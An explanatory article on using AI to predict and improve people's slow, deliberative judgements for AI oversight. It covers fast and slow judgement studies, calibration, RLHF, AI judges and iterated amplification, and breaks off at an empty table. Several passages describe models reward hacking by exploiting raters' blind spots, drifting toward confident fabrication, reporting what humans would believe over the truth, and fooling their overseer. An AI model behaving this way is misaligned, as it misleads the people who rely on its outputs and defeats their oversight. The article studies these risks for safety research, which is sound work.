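# Using AI to predict and improve human deliberative judgement

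## What are deliberative judgement and calibration?

Deliberative judgement is the answer a person gives to a question after extended reasoning, research or discussion. It matters to AI safety because people train and supervise AI systems largely by judging their outputs, and nobody has time to think hard about every output. To address this, researchers have trained AI systems to predict what people would conclude after long thought, and have built AI tools that help people deliberate. To tell whether either approach works, they need a standard for good judgement. Part of that standard is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true.

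### Fast and slow judgement

In May 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for US president, told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but "actually cut it". Anyone can guess in thirty seconds whether that is true, but checking it properly takes an hour or more. Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, checked the claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He obtained the state's spending totals for six fiscal years, compared them over two periods, interviewed six people and rated the claim False. Spending had risen about 24%, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002 to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007.

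The guess is a fast judgement and the checked answer is a slow one. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) distinguishes the two mainly by how long they take. Fast judgements take roughly 30 seconds or less, while slow ones may involve lengthy reasoning, research, experiments and talking with other people. This resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 and System 2 thinking, but it doesn't depend on the mental process, so a quick piece of analytical reasoning still counts as fast. The paper's examples of slow judgement include a juror's verdict and a doctor's advice after a thorough examination.

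A single slow judgement could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments* by Ought, a research organisation that worked on the same project and also used the Romney quotation as an example. Fast judgements take very little time, and on many questions they carry some information about what the slow judgement will be. This isn't true of every question, since a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea what the answer will be.

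### The truth, the person's conclusion and the conclusion with ideal help

Suppose a voter called Ann looks into Romney's claim. She finds the dollar totals and decides that the claim is false. Then she considers inflation. According to figures Jacobson took from a second budget source, inflation-adjusted spending fell by about 0.3% over the five years, so Ann decides that the claim is true and stops there. If she had kept going, she might have considered the point that settled the matter for Jacobson, which was that Romney's unqualified claim to have cut spending is most naturally measured in unadjusted dollars.

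Ann's slow judgement is "true", though with better help it might well have been "false". If a scorer goes by PolitiFact, the ground truth (the answer treated as correct) is also "false". PolitiFact's verdict deserves some caution, because it is a judgement too. Evans and colleagues used PolitiFact's verdicts as ground truth, but noted that they could have modelled each one as an especially slow judgement by an expert.

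People have tried to define what a person would conclude with ideal help. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2018) define a person's deliberated judgement as, roughly, the propositions she will consider well-grounded once she has duly weighed all the relevant arguments. An argument can "trump" another, making it ineffective in her eyes, and can itself be trumped by a third. This happened to Ann, except that she never reached the third argument. They call an argument decisive if no argument in the full set ever trumps it. The full set may be the arguments available at the time, or every possible argument, including those nobody has discovered yet. In either case, an adviser will only ever have part of it.

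This definition depends on what the particular person finds convincing, so two people can deliberate equally fully and reach different deliberated judgements. For example, someone who cares about fairness may change their ranking of options because of a fairness objection, while another person keeps the same ranking.

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a person who has a few days to answer a question, with all the usual tools and an oracle that immediately answers any other question she asks. The oracle gives the answer she would have reached by the same process if she had started with that other question. If J is the oracle's answers and R<sup>J</sup> is the answers she gives after consulting it, then J reflects her considered judgement when J = R<sup>J</sup>, that is, when further reflection doesn't change her answers.

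Even a deliberative judgement can be wrong. In the essay's example, a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would not know what to ask. Someone who lacks the relevant data and cannot collect it could not work out the exact weight of Mars, however long they reflected.

So a system can do perfectly by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that predicts Ann's slow judgement without error will report that Romney cut spending. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the gap is dangerous. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. They train a component called the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using only situations simple enough for people to label with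 confidence. Two different reporters could pass that training. One translates the AI's internal model of the vault into terms people use, and so gives the answer that people should believe. The other predicts what people would believe after seeing the video. Their answers agree until somebody steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. Then the first reporter answers that the diamond has gone, and the second that it is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces them.

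### Calibration and the Brier score

Ann's verdict of "true" doesn't show how sure she is, but a probability does. If one person gives enough probabilities, an observer can check them against which claims turned out to be true. A person is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which she assigns a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a true claim coded as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Evans and colleagues asked their participants to minimise this same quantity under its plainer name, mean squared error. Take ten claims of which eight are true, and three people who each give one probability to all ten:

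| Stated probability | Penalty for each of the 8 true claims | Penalty for each of the 2 false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person at 95% does better on every true claim but worse overall, because her two confident errors account for 1.805 of her 1.825 penalty points. In general, if a fraction p of the claims is true and a person states q for each, her average score per claim is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term measures miscalibration. It is zero for the person at 80%, 0.0225 for the one at 95% and 0.09 for the one at 50%. The first term, 0.16 here, doesn't depend on which number she picks, as long as she gives every claim the same one.

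To reduce the first term, she has to separate likely claims from unlikely ones, which calibration does not require. Suppose half of a hundred claims are true. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but she tells her listeners nothing about which claims are more likely to be true. Another person gives 90% to fifty of the claims, 45 of which are true, and 10% to the other fifty, five of which are true. She is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. An overconfident person who sorts claims well can also score better than a calibrated person who cannot sort them at all, so it helps to look at calibration and the overall score separately.

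Ten claims are too few to establish anyone's calibration. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, exactly eight will be true in only about 30% of batches of ten, so a judge who gives each claim 80% can be well calibrated even when seven or nine are true.

### How ratings train AI systems, and where they fail

The usual method for turning human judgement into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' preferences. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. RLHF therefore already includes a predictor of human judgement, though the judgements it predicts are often made rather quickly.

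In a variant, developers write down principles and an AI uses them to do the rating. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement, since people still have to write them and decide whether the results are acceptable. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) counts both this variant and the original method among those informed by human judgement. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), however, the move to AI raters weakens the case for relying on human feedback as a corrective.

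Under either method, the model learns to produce whatever gets a good rating. This is close to learning to be right when the rater can check the answer, but it may not be when she can't. For example, a rater with one minute and no budget figures might compare two answers about Romney, one hedged and accurate, the other fluent, confident and built on an invented total. She may well prefer the second, and training will then push the model towards confidently making things up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that users favour fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs, even when these make them less sceptical.

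Raters' random mistakes would do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many thousands of ratings, but biases that raters share would remain. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give some well-known examples in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*: an irrelevant extra option can shift people's preference between two others, and a number people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it.

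Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, after enough training, a model's remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This happens because reviewers mark answers down for the errors they notice, and training discourages those kinds of error but not the ones they miss, so the work looks better than it is. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors in this way instead of doing the task better. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without clear criteria, but deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system is much harder to supervise.

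### Overseeing what people come to believe

The general difficulty is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. The first, from 2016, is the problem of training AI systems well with only a limited amount of human oversight. The second, from 2022, is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In practice, one problem can occur without the other. For example, a company with a million simple outputs and ten reviewers has the first problem, while a reviewer who can't follow the one proof she has to check has the second. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists both among five bottlenecks in human supervision, as limited attention and as limits on what a person has the expertise to verify. The other three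 are biased judgement, contested values and weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from an ideal in which the overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorse the output. Amplified oversight has a less ambitious goal, and the AI itself helps the overseers reach it. It is unclear how far these methods have reached everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

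One part of this work is epistemic oversight, which means checking whether an AI's answers and arguments lead people towards true and well-calibrated beliefs. Checking the accuracy of each sentence isn't enough. An AI could accurately tell Ann that inflation-adjusted spending fell slightly, but omit the dollar totals and leave her 95% sure that Romney was right. She would be worse off than before she asked, even though every statement in the answer was accurate.

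AI can predict people's judgements or help people make them. A predictor estimates what someone would conclude and gives that estimate in place of their answer. Arbital describes an extreme version, in which the system asks its user about 1% of questions and predicts their answers to the rest. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans sketches an agent that takes whichever action would get the highest approval after slow judgement. An assistant leaves the decision to the person and tries to improve it, for instance by finding evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied such an assistant for people who fact-check AI outputs. Debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a judge, is also a form of assistance. Amplification combines assistance and prediction, because people think with AI help and a model then learns to predict what they conclude.

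Predicting a person's judgement and improving it need different tests. A predictor succeeds when it matches the judgement the person would have reached, including any mistakes. The test for an assistant is whether she ends up nearer the truth, which may mean abandoning the conclusion she would have reached alone. Because an assistant can change her mind, it can also talk her out of a correct answer, which a prediction she never reads cannot do.

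Calibration matters for the predictor as well as for the person. Ought wanted systems whose stated confidence stays accurate on questions unlike those in their training, so that they could act cautiously or ask a human for guidance on such questions. If a model gives 55% to a claim like Romney's, its user knows that somebody should look up the budget, but she would get no such warning from an unfounded 95%.

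## Can AI predict what people would conclude after longer thought?

In 2018, AI could predict people's slow judgements only modestly better than a constant guess. In the main test, by Evans and colleagues, the best model's predictions on estimation questions were typically about 31 percentage points away from the probability a person eventually gave, compared with 37 points for always predicting 50%. Language models have since become far better at understanding questions and working out the answers, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with them. The closest recent evidence is that AI judges match experts' ratings well on some tasks and poorly on others.

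### Using cheap answers to predict expensive ones

To predict people's slow judgements, Evans and colleagues proposed training a model on many fast judgements and only a few slow ones, because slow judgements take so long to collect. A million of them at five hours each would take five million hours of work. People could make 600 guesses of 30 seconds each in the time one slow judgement takes.

People's quick judgements are often close to the ones they reach after longer thought. If a person finds a question very easy, or hopelessly hard, her answer after ten minutes will be much the same as her answer after ten seconds. A model that learned to recognise those questions could predict many slow judgements from quick ones, which are easier to collect. Other people's answers also help. In a technique called collaborative filtering, a film service predicts someone's rating of a film from the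 ratings of people with similar tastes, and the same approach can be used to predict judgements.

Evans illustrated the task with the Romney claim. Alice gives it 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds, 25% after 540 seconds and 0% after days of research. Bob starts at 55%, then moves to 70% and stays there. The model has to predict Alice's final 0% from the other numbers, many of which will be missing. Evans chose Alice's final answer as the target, rather than the truth, because he was ultimately interested in judgements that depend on preferences.

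Evans and colleagues collected their own data because existing datasets were unsuitable. Film reviews, referees' scores for academic papers and court verdicts are slow judgements, but they don't come with a quick first answer from the same person, and nobody knows whether a given referee spent ten minutes or two hours.

### The two tasks

In the Fermi task, people used rough mental estimates to judge whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. In both tasks they answered with a probability.

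Each person answered each question three times. On Fermi, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, 60 more to revise it into a medium answer, and another 180 for a slow answer. On Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slow judgements took at most four and a quarter minutes on Fermi and eight minutes on Politifact, far less than a professional fact-checker would spend. People could stop early, so slow judgements could be much quicker than this.

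In a pilot, the researchers used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but found it hard to design payments that rewarded honest effort. Some schemes would have encouraged people to answer 50% to every question, and others to look up the Fermi answers. For the main study, they recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and a third of those judgements were slow. The Politifact data contained 7,974 judgements from 594 people on 1,769 statements. The median participant in each task answered only five questions.

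### How the models were scored

Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives to question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium and 2 for the slow, and write ĥ for the model's prediction of it. If T is the set of question-and-person pairs held back for testing, the score is

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

where the sum runs over all the pairs in T. This is like a Brier score with the person's own slow answer in place of the truth. If Ann ends at 90% and the model predicted 70%, the penalty is 0.04.

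Evans and colleagues drew the test pairs of person and question at random from the whole dataset, so the training data often included other people's answers to a test question and the same person's answers to other questions. For each test pair, they removed the person's medium answer from the training data, and four times out of five they removed the fast answer too.

They also hid many of the slow answers in the training data, to imitate a researcher who had collected mostly fast ones. Under "light" masking, 10% of the training pairs kept their slow answer. Under "heavy" masking, only 3% did, and 90% kept only the fast answer. If everyone had used all the time allowed, the heavily masked data would have taken about a tenth as much human time to collect as the full data.

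The researchers compared several models:

- **K-nearest neighbours and SVD** are standard collaborative filtering methods. The first predicts a person's answer from those of people who have answered similarly, and the second describes each person and each question by a few learned numbers. Both treated "Ann after 15 seconds" and "Ann after four minutes" as two unrelated people.
- **Neural collaborative filtering** used a neural network to predict the whole sequence of a person's answers over time. A linear version forced the answers to change at a steady rate.
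- **Hierarchical linear regression** pooled everybody's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time. It used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person.
- **Clairvoyant** had access to the true answer, and predicted that everyone would give it with full confidence. **Clairvoyant Mean** also had the true answer, but predicted the average probability that people give to true claims or to false ones.

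The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) that Evans and colleagues reported for each model, starting with the best on unmasked Fermi data.

| Model | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
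| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

On unmasked Fermi data, the best model, hierarchical regression, had an error of 0.098, about 29% lower than the 0.138 from always guessing 50%. On Politifact, the best model reduced the error by only about 10%. The neural networks, which the researchers had expected to do well, were hardly better than always guessing 50% on Fermi.

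Hierarchical regression performed best, which is a bad sign because it predicts Ann's answer from other people's answers to the same question. It would have no data to use if nobody had answered that question yet. Models that were also designed to learn about Ann or the question were no more accurate as a result.

The results under masking are more encouraging. With heavy masking, SVD still scored 0.112 on Fermi, keeping about 70% of its advantage over the constant guess with roughly a tenth of the human time. However, the researchers did not train a model on slow answers alone at the same cost, so the table doesn't show whether a mixture is a better use of the budget. In the pilot, Evans compared different mixtures on a fixed budget. He concluded that models benefited from answers given with time for research or calculation, so spending almost the whole budget on the quickest guesses was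 not the best choice. But the target in the pilot was the computed answer or PolitiFact's verdict, not a participant's own slow judgement.

### Why knowing the truth predicted people badly

The Clairvoyant model had the correct answer for every claim but came last by a wide margin, because it predicted that people would be certain when they were often unsure. For example, if a claim is true and Ann's final judgement is 60%, Clairvoyant's prediction of 100% incurs a penalty of 0.16, while a constant guess of 50% incurs only 0.01. People were not confident and right often enough for Clairvoyant to beat the constant guess.

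Clairvoyant always predicts the truth, so its score is also the Brier score of the participants' slow judgements. That score was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

We can also use the table to calculate the average probability that people gave to the correct answer. If a person gives it probability x, Clairvoyant's penalty is (1 − x)² and the constant guess's penalty is (x − 0.5)². Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.75 − x. On Fermi, the average penalties differ by 0.216 − 0.138 = 0.078, so the average x was about 0.67. On Politifact, it was about 0.65.

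Clairvoyant Mean allows for this hesitancy, and its error on Fermi was 0.111, about half of Clairvoyant's. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that a language model strong enough to work out the true answers itself could improve the predictions. The gain would probably be largest where other people's answers are scarce. On unmasked Fermi data, hierarchical regression already did better than Clairvoyant Mean, because people's answers, unlike the truth alone, show which questions people find hard or tend to get wrong.

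### What was wrong with the data

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because fast and slow answers were too similar. The slow answers were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

Participants in the pilot had up to 320 seconds on Fermi and 540 on Politifact. Between the shortest and the longest period, the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 79% on Fermi but only from 56% to 65% on Politifact. On Politifact, only 12% of people crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Their squared error (Brier score) on Politifact tended to rise with time because confidence grew faster than accuracy. FHI, the Oxford institute where Evans worked, wrote in its summary of the project that people give better answers in both domains when they have more time, but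 on Politifact in the pilot this was true of the share of correct answers and not of Brier scores.

The differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Evans and colleagues ranked the Fermi participants by their scores on half of the data and then checked how they did on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The typical participant answered five questions, so a model had little chance of learning, for example, that someone was good at science and poor at sport. The answers also carried little information, since people mostly gave 95% or more to easy questions and 50–55% to hard ones.

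Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for models to learn which wordings signal a difficult question. The researchers tried language models, but these overfitted, meaning that they learned quirks of the training questions that did not carry over to others.

For a future attempt, they recommended tasks that need more research and on which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. They also wanted many more answers per person, practice questions to reduce noise, and responses richer than a single probability. They suggested recording how people deliberate, for example by logging their searches. They had started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ought has since discontinued the app that collected the answers, but the data and code remain public, along with its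 script for generating new Fermi questions.

### What language models have changed

A model no longer needs millions of training questions to interpret a political claim, so the shortage of questions matters much less than it did in 2018. Better models don't solve the other two problems, which concern the human data. Nobody appears to have published a direct follow-up, in which the same people give fast and slow answers and a model predicts each person's slow answer.

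*Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (Nighojkar, Moydinboyev et al., 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI can predict what people would conclude after longer thought. The researchers collected fast and slow answers from 60 people on 45 short reasoning problems. In the fast phase, participants read a premise, solved a riddle as a distraction, and then had a few seconds to rate how likely a conclusion was on a six-point scale from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". In the slow phase, they saw the premise and conclusion together, had two minutes to answer, and wrote down their reasoning.

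Language models then predicted what share of people would choose each option. The predictions improved when Nighojkar and colleagues prompted a model with different personalities, such as "organised" or "anxious", and weighted the answers to fit the human data. These predictions are about how a group will divide, not what Ann will conclude. They also modelled the fast and slow answers separately, and noted that the fast answers might help to predict the slow ones, but left that for later work.

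### Reproducing the judgement of experts

Other researchers have tried to predict careful answers directly, without using fast ones. Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has built AI judges that rate chatbots' answers about news as its experts would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Distillation usually means training a fast model to predict a slower process, as it does in amplification, but here the engineers mostly rewrote an existing model's instructions and the steps it follows.

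Senior journalists, policy specialists and former intelligence officials first assessed AI answers in interviews and explained their reasoning. A small group turned the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts then independently applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If experts still differed for good reasons, a larger group considered the case and took a majority vote if necessary. The engineers revised the AI judge until it matched the resulting labels as closely as they could manage, then tested it on answers they had kept back.

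*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same organisation, added a task in which the judge checks factual claims. The table below shows both papers' results on the held-back items. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the experts agreed before adjudication, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. F1 measures how well the AI judge matched the final labels, combining the share of its positive calls that were right with the share of real positives that it found. Weighted F1 counts common categories more heavily, while macro F1 counts every category equally.

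| Task | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge, weighted F1 | AI judge, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Is the factual claim supported? | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

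The judge did worst at checking factual claims, the task most like Politifact, and experts also agreed least on that task. Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how strictly experts read a claim. For example, experts differed on whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" hold some view. Ann had the same kind of difficulty with Romney's phrase "actually cut it."

The weighted F1 of 0.75 on that task makes the judge look better than it is. The experts labelled about 80% of the test claims as supported, so a judge that always answered "supported" would agree with them on about 80% of claims and get a weighted F1 of about 0.71. The AI judge agreed with them on 74%. Unlike the constant answer, it found many of the unsupported claims, but it also rejected many claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 of those rejections and found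 that 60% were either correct or involved real ambiguity, so some of the judge's apparent errors were due to weaknesses in the labels.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the experts' input was essential. They asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own standards for source quality. On identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge had a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code working alone. Some of this gap must come from the agents not knowing the experts' rules, since they had never seen the experts' categories and the experts counted all commercial content as a bad source by definition. The comparison, which Goldfarb and colleagues call preliminary, can't show how well a model would do if given the written standards.

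These judges can assess an answer that no human has rated yet, which hierarchical regression could not do. But the task is easier in another respect, because the experts were applying a written procedure and the AI judge had a version of it. Experts agreed more after the researchers refined the procedure, with alpha for the type of source rising from 0.74 to 0.82 on the validation set. Predicting what somebody will conclude after a week of reading, with no procedure to follow, is a different task. It is also unclear how many of the labels needed slow thought, since the experts gave no quick first answers and an experienced journalist can classify most news outlets at a glance.

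### Does an AI judge's confidence carry over to new subjects?

F1 only scores verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a judge's stated confidence is accurate or stays accurate on new subjects. Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, using 13 AI judges in eight domains, including arithmetic, reading comprehension, summarisation and computer code. Each judge stated the probability that another model's answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction to those probabilities in one domain, applied it in another, and checked whether the Brier score improved, across 1,176 combinations.

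The uncorrected probabilities from eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. One common correction, Platt scaling, fits a two-parameter curve to the judge's stated confidence. When Afrin and Shihab used a curve fitted in another domain, it made the score worse in 34% of cases. They could fit a simpler correction, which moves all the probabilities towards or away from 50%, with only 16 labelled examples from the new domain. This made the score worse in 9% of cases and lowered the average to about 0.243.

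Stronger judges gave better probabilities to begin with, so a correction fitted on another domain could do more harm. For four mid-sized judges, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the probabilities worse in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, had a Brier score of 0.232 (lower is better). Platt scaling from another domain raised its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 examples from the same domain lowered it by the same amount. These results are at most a hint about current systems, because the study had only one frontier judge and 40 questions per domain, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

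The same paper gives a simple argument for why some local labels are necessary. Suppose two new domains look identical to the judge, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must assign the same probability in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab scored the judges against correctness under fixed rules, such as whether code passed its tests, rather than against human judgements. But the argument holds for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether Ann will end up believing a claim.

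### What a good test would need

A better test than the 2018 one would start with questions on which people change their minds when they have more time. The researchers would have to let participants work for hours on some of them, and check that a good share finish on the other side of 50% from where they started. They should also report the score of a model that simply repeats each person's fast answer. The 2018 results include no such baseline, and without it a model can look good just because people rarely changed their answers. It would also help to have several careful people answer the same questions independently, since a low alpha like the one for factual claims suggests that the slow answers depend partly on who gave them.

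The test questions should be new to the model. In 2018 the same question could appear in both training and testing, which suited models that average other people's answers. Language models' training data may also include PolitiFact's published verdicts. Nighojkar and colleagues wrote new problems for this reason, and Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of their prompts every month to keep up with events. Some questions should also be ones that careful people get wrong. As models get better at finding the truth, they could repeat the Clairvoyant model's mistake, and only such questions can distinguish a model that predicts Ann's answers from one that predicts the facts.

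Testing calibration would also require a different kind of prediction. The 2018 models predicted each person's slow answer as a single number. A prediction of 50% could mean that Ann will probably stay undecided, or that she will end up certain but the model can't predict which way. A user would want to treat those cases very differently. A model should therefore give probabilities for the different answers Ann might reach, and researchers should check them on subjects absent from its training. They would need some slow judgements from each new subject to correct the model's confidence. If 16 are enough, as they often were for Afrin and Shihab, and each takes five hours, that is 80 hours of work per subject.

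## How does amplification build better judgements from predicted ones?

Amplification improves the judgement that a model learns to predict. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and she combines their answers into a better one than she could have reached alone. Engineers then train the model to predict her combined answers, and she uses the improved model on harder questions. This whole cycle has worked on small algorithmic puzzles, with a computer program in the person's place. Nobody appears to have shown it working with people on questions too hard for them. In a 2026 test, the strongest models did slightly worse, on average, when they answered a question one part at a time.

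### The loop

The standard version, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification, comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). It trains a model X as follows:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. She can then ask others, choosing each one in the light of the answers so far.
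3. She combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train X to give her combined answer straight away, without the smaller questions.
5. The improved X replaces the old one as her assistant, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person, and it learns to copy the simple answers she can give on her own. She can then use X's answers to work on slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too.

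The fourth step, distillation, is a form of slow-judgement prediction. Ought pointed out that in the early rounds, when the help is weak, distillation resembles the task in the 2018 prediction study. The target improves in later rounds. If X<sub>n</sub> is the model after n rounds, then X<sub>n+1</sub> learns to predict what the person concludes with help from copies of X<sub>n</sub>.

Having a person work through every training question would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. This second model produces most of the training examples. It needs relatively few human demonstrations because it only has to learn these two steps, but it needs new ones throughout training because the answers being combined change as X improves.

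*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and the network learns to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no standard for a good answer other than the way the person splits questions and combines the results.

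### One question through two rounds

Suppose Ann has one minute per question, and her first assistant can only look up figures in budget documents. In round one, she has to say how much Massachusetts's spending changed between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2007. She asks for the two totals and answers that spending rose by about 24%. For another question, about the change after inflation, she asks for the adjusted figures and answers that spending fell slightly. After she has answered many such questions, engineers train a new assistant to answer them in one step.

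In round two, Ann judges Romney's claim that he "actually cut" the government. She asks the new assistant how spending changed in dollars and after inflation, and learns that it rose in dollars but fell after inflation. When she did the research herself, she stopped at this point and decided that the claim was true. This time she has used only a few seconds, so she also asks which measure people normally mean by a spending cut. The assistant answers unadjusted dollars, and Ann concludes that the claim is false. The next model learns to predict that verdict directly from the claim.

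The extra time helped only because Ann thought of the third question. If she had stopped after the second, the next model would have learned to answer "true", and nothing in the loop would have corrected it, because the training doesn't use PolitiFact's verdict.

### HCH and approval after reflection

If the loop ran forever and every model imitated its target perfectly, a person whom Christiano calls Hugh could consult a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. Hugh would be consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), named this process HCH, after the title of his post, *Humans Consulting HCH*. He offered it as his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, but admitted that it had plenty of problems. HCH closely resembles the oracle in Arbital's definition of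 considered judgement.

A reader raised the problem in the comments that many different machines, some of them weird, might fit the definition. For example, if Hugh always puts the whole question to the machine and repeats its reply, any reply fits the definition. A tree of limited depth avoids this because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help. Christiano also described a version that engineers could build, with a real prediction program in place of the perfect imitation. He guessed that it would be less capable than the program it was built from.

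In Christiano's earlier idea, an agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Evans gave this idea as his reason for predicting slow judgements, such as those made after five days of thought.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If he instead rates the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge will collapse, the agent takes the detour.

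Such an agent is limited by Hugh's judgement as well as its own. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. An agent that searched widely enough could also find actions that fool him. Hugh therefore needs to be at least somewhat more capable than the agent he is rating, and amplification is meant to achieve this by letting him consult copies of it. The idea of approval-directed agents doesn't depend on amplification in particular. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* treats these agents and the amplification algorithms for building them as two separate foundations of Christiano's work.

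### How errors compound, and what checking recovers

Suppose an answer depends on ten sub-answers that must all be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If each of the ten in turn depended on ten others that were 95% reliable, the chance that all hundred were right would be about 0.6%. For a 95% chance that all of the original ten are right, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

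She can get much of the reliability back by asking several copies the same question. The table assumes yes-or-no sub-questions and copies that make mistakes independently.

| How she settles each sub-question | Chance that one sub-answer is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
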